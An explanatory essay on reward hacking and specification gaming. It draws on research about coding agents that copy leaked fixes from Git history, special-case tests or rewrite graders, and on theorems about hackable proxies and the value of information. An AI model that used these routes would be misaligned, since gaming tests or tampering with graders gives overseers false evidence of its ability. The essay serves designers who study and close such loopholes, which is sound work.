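# Why capable optimisers exploit the routes left open to them, and how designers close those routes

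## What counts as an open route

Reward hacking, which many researchers also call specification gaming, occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system earns a high score in a way that its designers would not accept as doing the task. It arises because designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they measure something close to it, such as points in a game, a human rater's approval or the number of tests a program passes. They then train or instruct the system to raise that measure. Doing so often brings the system closer to the designers' goal, but sometimes the system finds a way to raise the measure without advancing the goal. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

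Many early examples came from video games and simulated robots. The problem now also affects agents that write software, because developers train and evaluate those agents on whether their code passes tests.

The *score* is the measured quantity that training rewards or that an agent tries to raise, and an *optimiser* is any process that searches for the options that score highest. The *intended goal* is what the designer wanted the score to stand for. A *route* is a way of raising the score. It is unintended if the designer would not accept the result as doing the task, and open if nothing stops the system from using it. An unintended route may be an *information route*, which works by learning something, such as a leaked answer, or an *influence route*, which works by changing something, such as the grader.

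### One bug and four ways to pass

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that runs the commands the model writes. A designer might give the agent a bug report and a copy of a software project as it stood on some past date. The agent is allowed to read files, run programs and edit code. When it finishes, a grader runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The agent scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

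The copy often contains more than the old code. Projects commonly keep their history in Git, which stores a snapshot, or commit, each time a developer records a change. Designers usually copy the whole public project and then reset it to the past date, but resetting only changes which commit is current. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the later commits, which may include the official fix for the bug, stay in the copy until someone prunes them. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two public test sets for coding agents, SWE-bench and later SWE-Bench Pro, shipped copies that still contained the fix.

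In such a copy the agent has at least four ways to score 1.

| What the agent does | Intended? | How it raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the cause of the bug and repairs it | Yes | By doing the task |
| Copies the later official fix from the stored history | No | Information: the agent learns the answer |
| Writes code that is right only for the inputs the tests use | No | Information: the agent learns or guesses what the tests check |
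| Alters the grader so that it reports a pass | No | Influence: the agent changes what produces the score |

Copying the official fix makes the program work, so a maintainer who only wants the bug gone would be glad of it. But the designer in the example wants to measure or train the ability to repair bugs, and a copied fix is no evidence of that ability. The same action can therefore be intended under one purpose and unintended under another. This makes definitions based on harm hard to apply here. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking as optimisation that maximises the measured reward while degrading the true objective. Whether copying qualifies depends on whether the true objective is a repaired program or a system that can repair bugs.

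Special-casing the tests leaves the program broken. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent, gives an example from code that computes determinants of matrices. The patch sends matrices with five or more rows to a different method, because the reported failure began at five rows, and leaves the defect in place. This counts as an information route because editing the project's code is part of the task, and the score rises from knowing which inputs will matter.

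An agent's attempt to alter the grader may or may not work. In the set-up that Kim and colleagues describe, the grader discards the agent's edits to any file in the hidden test set, so weakening one of those tests is not an open route. Edits to other test files survive and can hide a failure. Kim and colleagues therefore record whether each suspicious act was *present* and whether it was *effective*, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the score.

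A route is also distinct from its *channel*, the source of information or influence it uses. The stored history is one channel that can serve two routes. An agent could copy the fix from it, or read the hidden tests there and write code tailored to them.

### Search by the agent and search by training

Two processes can discover these routes. One is the agent's own planning as it works. Gui prints the written reasoning of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a Linux kernel task. The model wrote that benchmark designers often copy a project at an old commit and that the fix might still be present. It then ran commands to look for commits that no branch points to.

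The other process is training. Reinforcement learning runs a model many times and strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score. Suppose in a few runs out of hundreds the agent happens to list the project's history, sees the fix and passes. Training makes listing the history more likely next time. After enough rounds the agent may start every task that way, though neither the designer nor the agent planned it.

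*Optimiser* covers both processes here, which is broader than some authors allow. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word for a system that searches internally for whatever scores well on an objective represented inside it. On that definition the training procedure is an optimiser (the "base optimizer"), but the trained network is one only if it runs such a search itself, not merely because its behaviour happens to maximise something. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward builds habits of thought into a network without making the network value reward. Even if that claim about motives is right, an agent that doesn't value its score can still have habits that scoring trained into it.

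It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is planning or repeating a shortcut it learned in training. Gui removed the later commits and blocked the network, found that nearly every model still went looking for the answer, and concluded that the models had learned the shortcut in earlier training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not observe their training. Both explanations could also be true, because training can produce an agent that plans.

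### Tampering, leakage and ordinary error

*Reward tampering* is narrower than reward hacking. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term for cases where an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, and explicitly exclude mere gaming of a reward function. They divide tampering by what the agent interferes with. The agent may change the function that computes the reward, as when the coding agent rewrites the test runner to always return a pass. Or it may corrupt the function's input, as when it plants a false results file for the runner to read. Special-casing the tests and copying the fix are not tampering, because the grader still runs as designed on the code the agent submitted.

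Usage of "reward tampering" varies. Wang and colleagues list it among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking. Here it means reward hacking that changes the mechanism producing the score.

*Data leakage* describes the state of the materials. The official fix has leaked as soon as the designer hands over an uncleaned copy, even if no agent ever opens it. Reward hacking begins when an agent gets a high score by using the fix. Leakage can also happen earlier, if developers trained the model on text that included the fix, and cleaning the copy doesn't prevent this.

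An agent may also try honestly to repair the bug, get it wrong, and pass because the tests don't catch the mistake. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses "false positive" for any wrong solution that passes, and treats reward hacking as the special case in which the agent actively exploits the evaluation. Kim and colleagues make the distinction by looking at the patch. It need not resemble the official fix, but it should repair the underlying behaviour in general, not just work around the reported example.

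That distinction works well enough for a single run. It weakens over many runs, because training rewards a wrong answer that happens to pass exactly as it rewards a right one. If a certain kind of wrong fix keeps passing, the training procedure will select for it, and the error becomes reward hacking, with the training procedure as the optimiser.

### Flawed scores and under-constrained environments

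A designer who finds an unintended route also has to decide what to repair. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, representing the work of more than 100 researchers, and sorts the cases of reward hacking by what needs repair. In some cases the score is flawed, and the system follows the scoring rules but misses the point of the task. In others the score is reasonable but the environment is under-constrained, so a glitch or an omission lets the system bypass the challenge.

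One example of a flawed score comes from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its in-game points, assuming that these would reflect progress towards finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

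For the under-constrained environment, they describe small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where each learning agent commands one unit. Rewards rose during training as the researchers had hoped, but when they watched the play, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents had control. The game's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over and did the fighting. This is an influence route because it changes who commands the units, but it is not tampering, because the machinery that computes the score stayed the same.

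Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, as the *StarCraft* case shows. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the rule at the edge of the map. If they had instead deducted points whenever the built-in player took over, the catalogue would have listed the same behaviour under flawed scores. The label depends more on the repair than on the behaviour, but it still helps designers decide where to look. In the bug-fixing example, special-casing suggests that the tests are too thin, while a copied fix or an altered grader suggests that the agent had access it didn't need.

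### Borderline cases

A model may have seen the official fix during its original training and write it out from memory. Gui counts this as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. A designer who wants to measure repair skill may be less satisfied, since the score will overstate it. But the agent did not go looking for the fix, and no change to the copied project would have prevented this. The case fits data leakage better than reward hacking, and the remedy is to choose tasks the model has not seen. The verdict can change if the agent then tries to fetch the fix. In one of Gui's runs, the model GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the video project FFmpeg had a fix for the bug and tried to download it. The blocked network stopped the attempt, and the model worked out a repair from the code.

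Reading the visible tests is easier to judge. They are part of the copy, programmers consult them all the time, and Kim and colleagues list reading them among the legitimate ways to learn a project's conventions. But an agent can misuse what it reads when it writes its code. The Qwen Team describes a run on a date-handling library in which the agent noticed that the visible tests used the default conversion factors and added a branch to detect those defaults. Editing a test can also be proper. In a case from the mathematics library SymPy, the official fix removed an error message that an old test expected, so an agent that rewrote the test to match the new behaviour was doing what the maintainers did.

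The hardest case is a routine history command that happens to show the answer. Programmers read old commits to find out when a bug appeared, but if their copy of the repository still contains later commits, the same command can print the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the later commits from SWE-Bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by almost seven percentage points. It attributes the largest drops to models that look through history during ordinary exploration.

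Researchers judge such commands differently. Gui looks at the aim, and treats a general listing of the history as honest even if it reveals later commits, as long as the command did not directly target them. Kim and colleagues ask whether the commit is later than the starting point, whether it concerns the same bug and whether the submitted patch reflects it. One of their runs, on the web framework Django, includes both acceptable and unacceptable lookups. The agent first read an older commit about a related change, which was ordinary debugging. Later it downloaded the official fix from the code-hosting site GitHub, and its patch made the same change. The Qwen Team is stricter and flags targeted searches of local history as shortcut behaviour, including a search for the number of the change that fixed the bug.

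By the definition of a route, an agent that submits a fix it read in a later commit got its score through an information route, whatever it was looking for, and the designer has reason to close that route. But Gui seems right to consider the agent's aim when judging whether it did anything wrong. A rule that condemned the command itself would catch a great deal of legitimate use. When Kim and colleagues searched 2,499 runs with deliberately broad rules, they flagged 546. A language model then reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed reward hacking in 31. Ordinary debugging with Git was among the common causes of false alarms.

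## The argument that an open route will be used

A coding agent that copies a stored fix and a boat that circles a lagoon for points seem to have little in common, but one argument predicts both. It has four premises:

1. The score does not register how the optimiser earned it.
2. Some unintended route yields more of what the score measures, after costs, than the intended route does.
3. The search can find that route.
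4. Nothing in the agent counts against taking it.

The conclusion is that the optimiser will take an unintended route.

By definition, an optimiser prefers the route that scores highest. If the score depends only on results, and an exploit scores higher than the intended route, the optimiser will not choose the intended route. It might pass over that exploit for something better, but anything that scores higher than the exploit also scores higher than the intended route, so it must be unintended too. Real optimisers are imperfect, so in practice this is a tendency rather than a certainty.

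The argument fails if any premise is false. Take the agent whose copy of a project still contains the official fix. If the grader gave zero to every run that opened a later commit, the agent would get no reward for copying the fix, even though the fix would pass the tests. If the bug were a misspelt variable name, the agent could repair it faster than it could search the history. If the agent never listed the history, it wouldn't find the fix. And it might find the fix but leave it alone because its training or instructions discourage copying.

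The premises about what the score registers and what the routes yield overlap, since a score that deducted enough for copying would make copying less rewarding. They are still worth separating because designers can address each one independently. Designers can change what the score registers by checking how an agent worked, or raise the score that honest work gets by making the task easier.

### What an exploit is worth

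Suppose a planning agent receives a reward of 10 for passing and nothing for failing, minus a penalty for effort. A route is then worth its chance of success times 10, minus the penalty. If the agent has a 30% chance of repairing the bug honestly, with a penalty of 1, honest work is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. An exploit that succeeds 95% of the time, with a penalty of 2, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, which makes it much the better choice even though it takes twice the effort.

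If honest success rises to 90%, honest work is worth 8, which is more than the exploit is worth. Honest work becomes the better choice above 85%. The exploit itself hasn't changed, so the same agent may cheat on hard tasks and work honestly on easy ones. Training provides some evidence of this too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a small model, trained on mathematics problems with language models as judges, learned to exploit the judges only on problems it could rarely solve.

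As agents improve, the problem may fade on any fixed set of tasks. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks, because an agent learns little from tasks it always passes. Exploits can also become easier as agents improve, through the same skills that make honest work easier.

A designer can also try to deter the exploit. Let *d* be the chance of detecting it and *F* the penalty on detection. If the agent keeps its reward either way, the exploit is worth 7.5 − *dF*, and honest work at 30% is worth more once *dF* exceeds 5.5. If detection also cancels the reward, and is equally likely whether or not the exploit succeeds, a smaller penalty is enough.

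| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the agent keeps the reward | Penalty needed if detection cancels the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 55 | more than 45.5 |
| 25% | more than 22 | more than 12.5 |
| 50% | more than 11 | more than 1.5 |
| 60% | more than 9.2 | none |

Detectors also flag honest runs, so a penalty large enough to deter exploits can discourage legitimate use. Suppose the agent keeps its reward when flagged, and the detector flags 10% of exploits and 2% of honest runs. The penalty must then exceed 5.5 ÷ 0.08, or about 69, which leaves honest work worth only about 0.6. If the detector flags 5% of honest runs, the penalty must exceed 110, honest work is worth −3.5, and the agent would do best to refuse the task. In this example, a deterrent penalty leaves honest work worth doing only if the false-alarm rate is below about 27% of the detection rate.

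An aversion to cheating adds a penalty to the same sum every time the agent cheats, so that penalty must exceed 5.5 to deter it. A weaker aversion makes no difference here, though it might on an easier task.

### Different behaviour, same score

Wang and colleagues propose the proxy compression hypothesis to explain why scores so often don't reflect how a system earned them. People care about many features of a system's behaviour, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but a score is usually a single number or a pass mark. Computing the score discards information, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. In their example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument earn the same reward. In the bug-fixing example, every way of passing earns a score of 1.

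The hypothesis includes two further mechanisms. Optimisation pushes the system towards behaviour whose faults the score doesn't capture, because high scores are often easier to reach that way. And when developers revise the evaluator while the system adapts to it, the evaluator and the system can end up with the same blind spots.

Compressing a task into a single number is not enough to make the score exploitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a single number can rank a task's outcomes perfectly. A score that adds the same constant to every outcome's true value gets every value wrong but still ranks the outcomes correctly. For hacking to occur, the score must omit or misjudge something that matters, and the search must be able to reach behaviour that scores higher because of that mistake.

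Designers can score the process as well as the result, by having a monitor read the agent's commands or by grading an explanation from the agent. This helps when the monitor catches the difference in question, but it adds another score with omissions of its own. Wahi describes a production system in which a judge checked the reasons a model gave for its findings. An automatic revision of the model's prompt raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

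So the argument holds even if the score reflects much of how the agent worked, as long as it fails to detect that one higher-scoring alternative is not the intended route.

### When a proxy must rank something wrongly

Whether an unintended route scores higher than the intended one depends on how closely the score's ranking of behaviours matches the ranking the designer would endorse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this mathematically by comparing *policies*, which are rules that set an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The measured reward, called the *proxy*, stands in for a true reward. The two are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

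Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because switching to a higher-scoring combination never leaves the owner worse off.

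That result depends on the robot having only eight combinations to choose from. If it can randomise among them, the second proxy fails too. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Skipping the kitchen and cleaning the attic 60% of the time scores higher on the proxy, at 0.6, but is worth only 0.6 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If an agent can vary all its action probabilities independently, even within a very small range, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats them all as equal.

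The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions usually counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and policies further along that direction earn more. If the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's, an agent that can take small steps in every direction can take one that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This is still true among policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, because there is room for small steps among them.

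For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They prove this by gradually altering the true reward until two policies that used to differ in value first tie. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it does not reverse the ranking of any pair.

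*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. The original statement required only that at least two of the policies behave differently, but it also needs to exclude lists whose action frequencies all lie on a single line. A list of two policies shows why, since a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally. The paper also derives the impossibility result for rich policy sets as a special case of a more general theorem.

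The existence result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but this is of limited use to designers because the construction starts from the true reward, which they couldn't write down.

### What happens to the features a score leaves out

The robot's owner lost nothing when the eight-option proxy ignored the kitchen. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an omission does harm the person the agent serves. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's score covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all the attributes.

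One example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The system's score counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two attributes in its score, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. After that, the score keeps rising but the total falls. When the score reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total is about 14.1, below the starting 16. A designer who checked early would have seen the score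 and the total value rising together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and spend the freed resources on an attribute its objective includes. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition is met if each attribute has diminishing returns and resource costs don't fall away.

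Leaving attributes out of the score is harmless in the model if the agent leaves those attributes unchanged, because any gain in score is then a real gain. It can also be safe if a person keeps updating the score to cover whatever currently matters most. That requires an agent that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

### From theorems to trained models

These results concern idealised agents, and it would be a mistake to read them as predictions about any particular trained model.

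A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if neither is the intended policy. Suppose the robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. This pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, and the owner prefers the kitchen. Yet a robot with time for all three rooms gets the most proxy reward by cleaning them all, which is also what the owner wants. The proxy's error does harm only if the robot has to choose, for example because the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms combined and there isn't time for all three.

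Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair of reward functions can be hackable because of policies that no search would reach. The researchers observe that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, although doing so would earn low proxy reward and high true reward. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

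The impossibility theorem also assumes that the agent can adjust each action probability independently. A language model can't, because there are far more texts it might have to respond to than weights that training can adjust. For infinite sets of policies without that freedom, Skalse and colleagues show that interesting unhackable proxies exist in some cases but not others. The theorem also counts even reversals too small for anybody to care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe optimisation that continues indefinitely, whereas real training stops.

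The theorems rightly put the burden of proof on the designer, who can't leave something out of the score and assume that the remaining errors are harmless. Whether a higher-scoring exploit exists in a given environment is still a factual question about that environment.

Suppose a complicated environment has 300 unintended routes, each with a 1% chance of beating the honest one, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none of them beats it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one does. A designer could examine any single route, rightly judge it very unlikely to beat the honest one, and still be wrong to expect that none of the 300 will. Closing half the routes only lowers the chance to about 78%. To bring it under 5%, the designer would have to leave no more than five open.

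The figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. If all 300 routes relied on one doubtful weakness, such as a possible fault in the network block, the chance that any of them works could be as low as 1%. Real environments probably lie between full independence and complete reliance on one weakness. Where many routes share a channel, closing that channel closes all of them.

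### Whether the search gets there

A route that yields more reward can go unused because the agent never tries it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Textbook theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that amount to exploring everything. Real agents don't explore this thoroughly, and one that tried every available action would soon destroy itself.

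The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly suggests that many current language models probably finish training without learning certain hacks that training would have rewarded, because they never happened to try them.

This objection is partly right. Lyu and colleagues write that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. Wahi likewise distinguishes what a system could do in principle from what a particular search can discover. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on both the route and the search, and designers have to check it for each pairing.

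But searches can be large. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of turning up in 100 attempts, a 63% chance in 10,000 and a better than 99% chance in 50,000. Wahi also notes that keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system's behaviour on the scorer's mistakes, so the search doesn't need to represent the flaw in the score.

An agent that plans can find an exploit by reasoning rather than by chance. The model in Gui's Linux kernel run inferred where the answer might be from how people usually build such tests. Designers can therefore learn little from exploration in training about what a capable agent may work out later, on a task where the exploit is new.

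### An agent that doesn't want reward

Turner mainly disputes a different assumption, common in arguments like this, that training an agent with reward produces an agent that wants reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. He calls an agent that wants reward a reward optimiser, and defines it as one that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

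Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were about rubbish, bins and picking things up. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would press it. Its past decisions were not about the button, so training has given it no tendency to pursue button presses. Its existing aims would also give it a reason not to press the button, because it could foresee that doing so would make it care about the button and that less rubbish would then reach the bin.

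He anticipates the reply that training selects for agents that get high reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness itself. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. Suppose an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for pursuing the goal, or for pursuing red objects, as for pursuing reward.

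Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select for reward-seeking over time. In his view, incomplete exploration would leave the system pursuing the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that they might well match in the first examples an agent meets, and that the agent could end up with task completion, reward or both as its goal.

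Christiano's point seems strong for a capable agent trained on many flawed scores, but weaker when training is short or the flaws are rare. Turner also said he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it now usually does. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and tests.

The argument that an open route will be used doesn't require the agent to want anything, because it also works if the training procedure is the optimiser. In that case, the route will be used if some runs happen to include an unintended behaviour that earns more reward than the intended one and nothing else in training discourages it.

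Turner's own account of reward supports this version. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, and special-casing the tests led to it, then training strengthens special-casing. The example of the red object assumes that the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal. An open route breaks that assumption, because the agent can get the reward without doing the task, and training then favours one behaviour over the other. His comparison with evolution also supports this version, because evolution spread behaviour that raised genetic fitness, even if it did not produce animals that pursue fitness.

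Training can quickly make a rare exploit common. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1% of its runs and works honestly in the rest. Exploits pass 95% of the time, and honest attempts pass 30%. After each round, the designer discards the failed runs and trains the model to reproduce the mix of behaviour among those that passed. Each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by 95/30, or about 3.2. Exploits make up half of all runs after four rounds and 91% after six. If the model had never used the exploit, the exploit's share would have stayed at zero.

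Raising the honest success rate to 90% slows the process but doesn't stop it, and exploits take about 85 rounds to reach half. The planning agent in the earlier example would have switched to honest work at that point, because the exploit took more effort. Passing doesn't depend on effort, so selection can favour an exploit that a planner would reject. Real training is less tidy, and the honest success rate usually changes during it.

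The same reasoning applies to an agent that initially avoids exploits. If this restraint lowers its pass rate, training that rewards only passes tends to weaken it. Designers can counter this by rewarding restraint itself, and restraint may also survive if earlier training favoured it strongly enough. The behavioral selection essay treats motives that fit the developer's intentions as at a disadvantage under a flawed reward. But it allows that they may survive, because models rarely train long enough to reach the best-scoring behaviour and what they learned beforehand still shapes what they do.

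Selection explains which behaviour becomes common in training, but it is less informative about what an AI will do afterwards. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives, and that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment. Turner's question about motives therefore still matters to a designer. An agent with a trained habit of reading the project history may lose its advantage when the later commits are removed, while an agent that aims at the score has a reason to look for another route.

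## Information the agent was not meant to see

An optimiser takes an unintended route only if it yields more than the intended one. For routes that give the agent information, decision theory defines this gain exactly. If looking at something carries no penalty, it never lowers the agent's best achievable expected score, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. It raises that score if what the agent sees might lead it to a better choice.

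### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that acting on more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high as acting on less, provided the extra evidence costs nothing. His three-page note answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined somebody thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor could work out the probability of a win from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride, or from everything known about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the second. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved an analogous result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had included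 a proof in a 1954 book.

Let *a* stand for an action, *h* for a possible state of the world and *e* for a possible result of looking. *P*(*h*, *e*) is the probability the agent gives to *h* and *e* together, and *u*(*a*, *h*) is what it gets from action *a* in state *h*. The theorem is then:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*)

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each result, while on the right it picks a single action without looking. The left side can't be smaller because the informed agent's choice is at least as good as the best single action for each result, so its total is at least as high. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that can set different tax rates in each US state can raise at least as much total income as one that must set the same rates everywhere, since it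 can also choose the same rates for every state.

The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the agent would see, because information that cannot improve the agent's choice has no value.

### What an answer key is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, had already named the difference between the two sides the *value of information* in 1966. It is the best expected result when the agent can observe something before acting, minus the best expected result when it can't. In one of Howard's examples, a company bids for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Knowing the lowest rival bid would let the company bid just beneath it, and the rise in expected profit is the most the company should pay a spy for that information.

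Suppose an agent takes a multiple-choice test with four options per question. It knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, so its expected score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. It then finds an answer key that is right 98% of the time. If it uses the key only for the questions it can't answer, its expected score rises by 0.292 to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.992. If it copied the key for every question, its expected score would be slightly lower, at 0.98, because it would also copy the key's mistakes on questions it knew.

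The answer key helps an agent less when the agent already knows more of the answers. If it knows a share *k* of them, the gain is 0.73 × (1 − *k*), which is 0.073 at 90% and zero at 100%. Copying is also harder to detect when the agent uses the key only for questions it can't answer. A designer who checked the agent's answers for the key's mistakes would expect to find them on only 0.8% of questions, or four in a test of 500.

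These figures assume that the grader marks against the true answers. If it marks against the same faulty key, an honest agent scores 0.688, since it loses marks for correct answers where the key is wrong, while an agent that copies every answer scores 1. The agent now gains from the key even on questions it could already answer correctly, because information is useful to it if it raises the score, whether or not it is true.

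Even an answer key that is right only 10% of the time can help an agent that knows how bad it is. If the key's errors are spread evenly over the other options, the agent can rule out the option the key gives and guess among the other three, which is right 30% of the time instead of 25%. But an agent that mistakenly trusted this key on the questions it was unsure of would score 0.64, below its original 0.70. Good's theorem is about the results an agent should expect given its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Training can correct such a mistake, because runs that relied on a bad key would tend to score lower.

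### When looking can hurt

Good's proof applies only when looking is free, the agent revises its probabilities by the standard rule, and the agent then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Looking must also not change what the actions are worth, and the possible results must be mutually exclusive, so that exactly one of them describes what the agent learns.

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an everyday case in which learning something changes the payoff. A reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography could, without any effort, find out who the villain is before choosing between them. That would spoil the novel and leave the reader with the biography, so the reader does better not to find out.

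Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and an observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position either side. The observer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so neither is worth buying before looking, when the chances are even. Suppose the hand is at 53. After looking, the observer knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The observer would lose at any other position too, because two of the three possibilities always have the wrong parity. An observer who knows this in advance should not look. Ahmed and Salow accept that their description of what the observer learns is open to dispute, but say a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on how that dispute turns out.

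Information can also harm the person who has it when other people react to their having it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games where moving first is an advantage. The second player can be worse off for seeing the first move, because the first player can then commit to a move and leave the second to adapt.

These exceptions don't help much against ordinary leaked answers. A coding agent that opens a file can usually read exactly what it contains, and a stored fix passes the tests just as well after the agent has read it. But a designer can create an exception, for instance by cancelling the score of any run that opens the file. The theorem then no longer applies, because the agent loses its score by looking.

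### Finding valuable information with a diagram

Calculating the value of every file in a large environment would be infeasible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that requires only a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for the score, and the others for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent can observe that fact before it acts.

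The researchers use the test to check whether a fact could give the agent any more information about the score, given its decision and everything else it observes. They draw an arrow from the fact to the decision, if there isn't one already, and then look for an open path between the fact and some part of the score that the decision affects. If every path is blocked, observing the fact has no value, whatever the numbers in the problem are. If a path is open, observing the fact has positive value for at least one set of numbers. The test covers only problems with a single decision, and only facts that the decision doesn't influence.

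The rule for whether a path is open is called *d-separation*. A path may run with or against the arrows, because an effect can be evidence about its cause. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the rule with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system can't observe the person's physical activity, but a fitness tracker reports a step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on the steps. Activity affects both the step count and the person's fitness, which is the system's score. The step count is useful to the system because it is evidence about activity. If the system could observe activity directly, the path would be blocked and the step count would add nothing. The distance estimate already adds nothing, because the system has the step count it came from.

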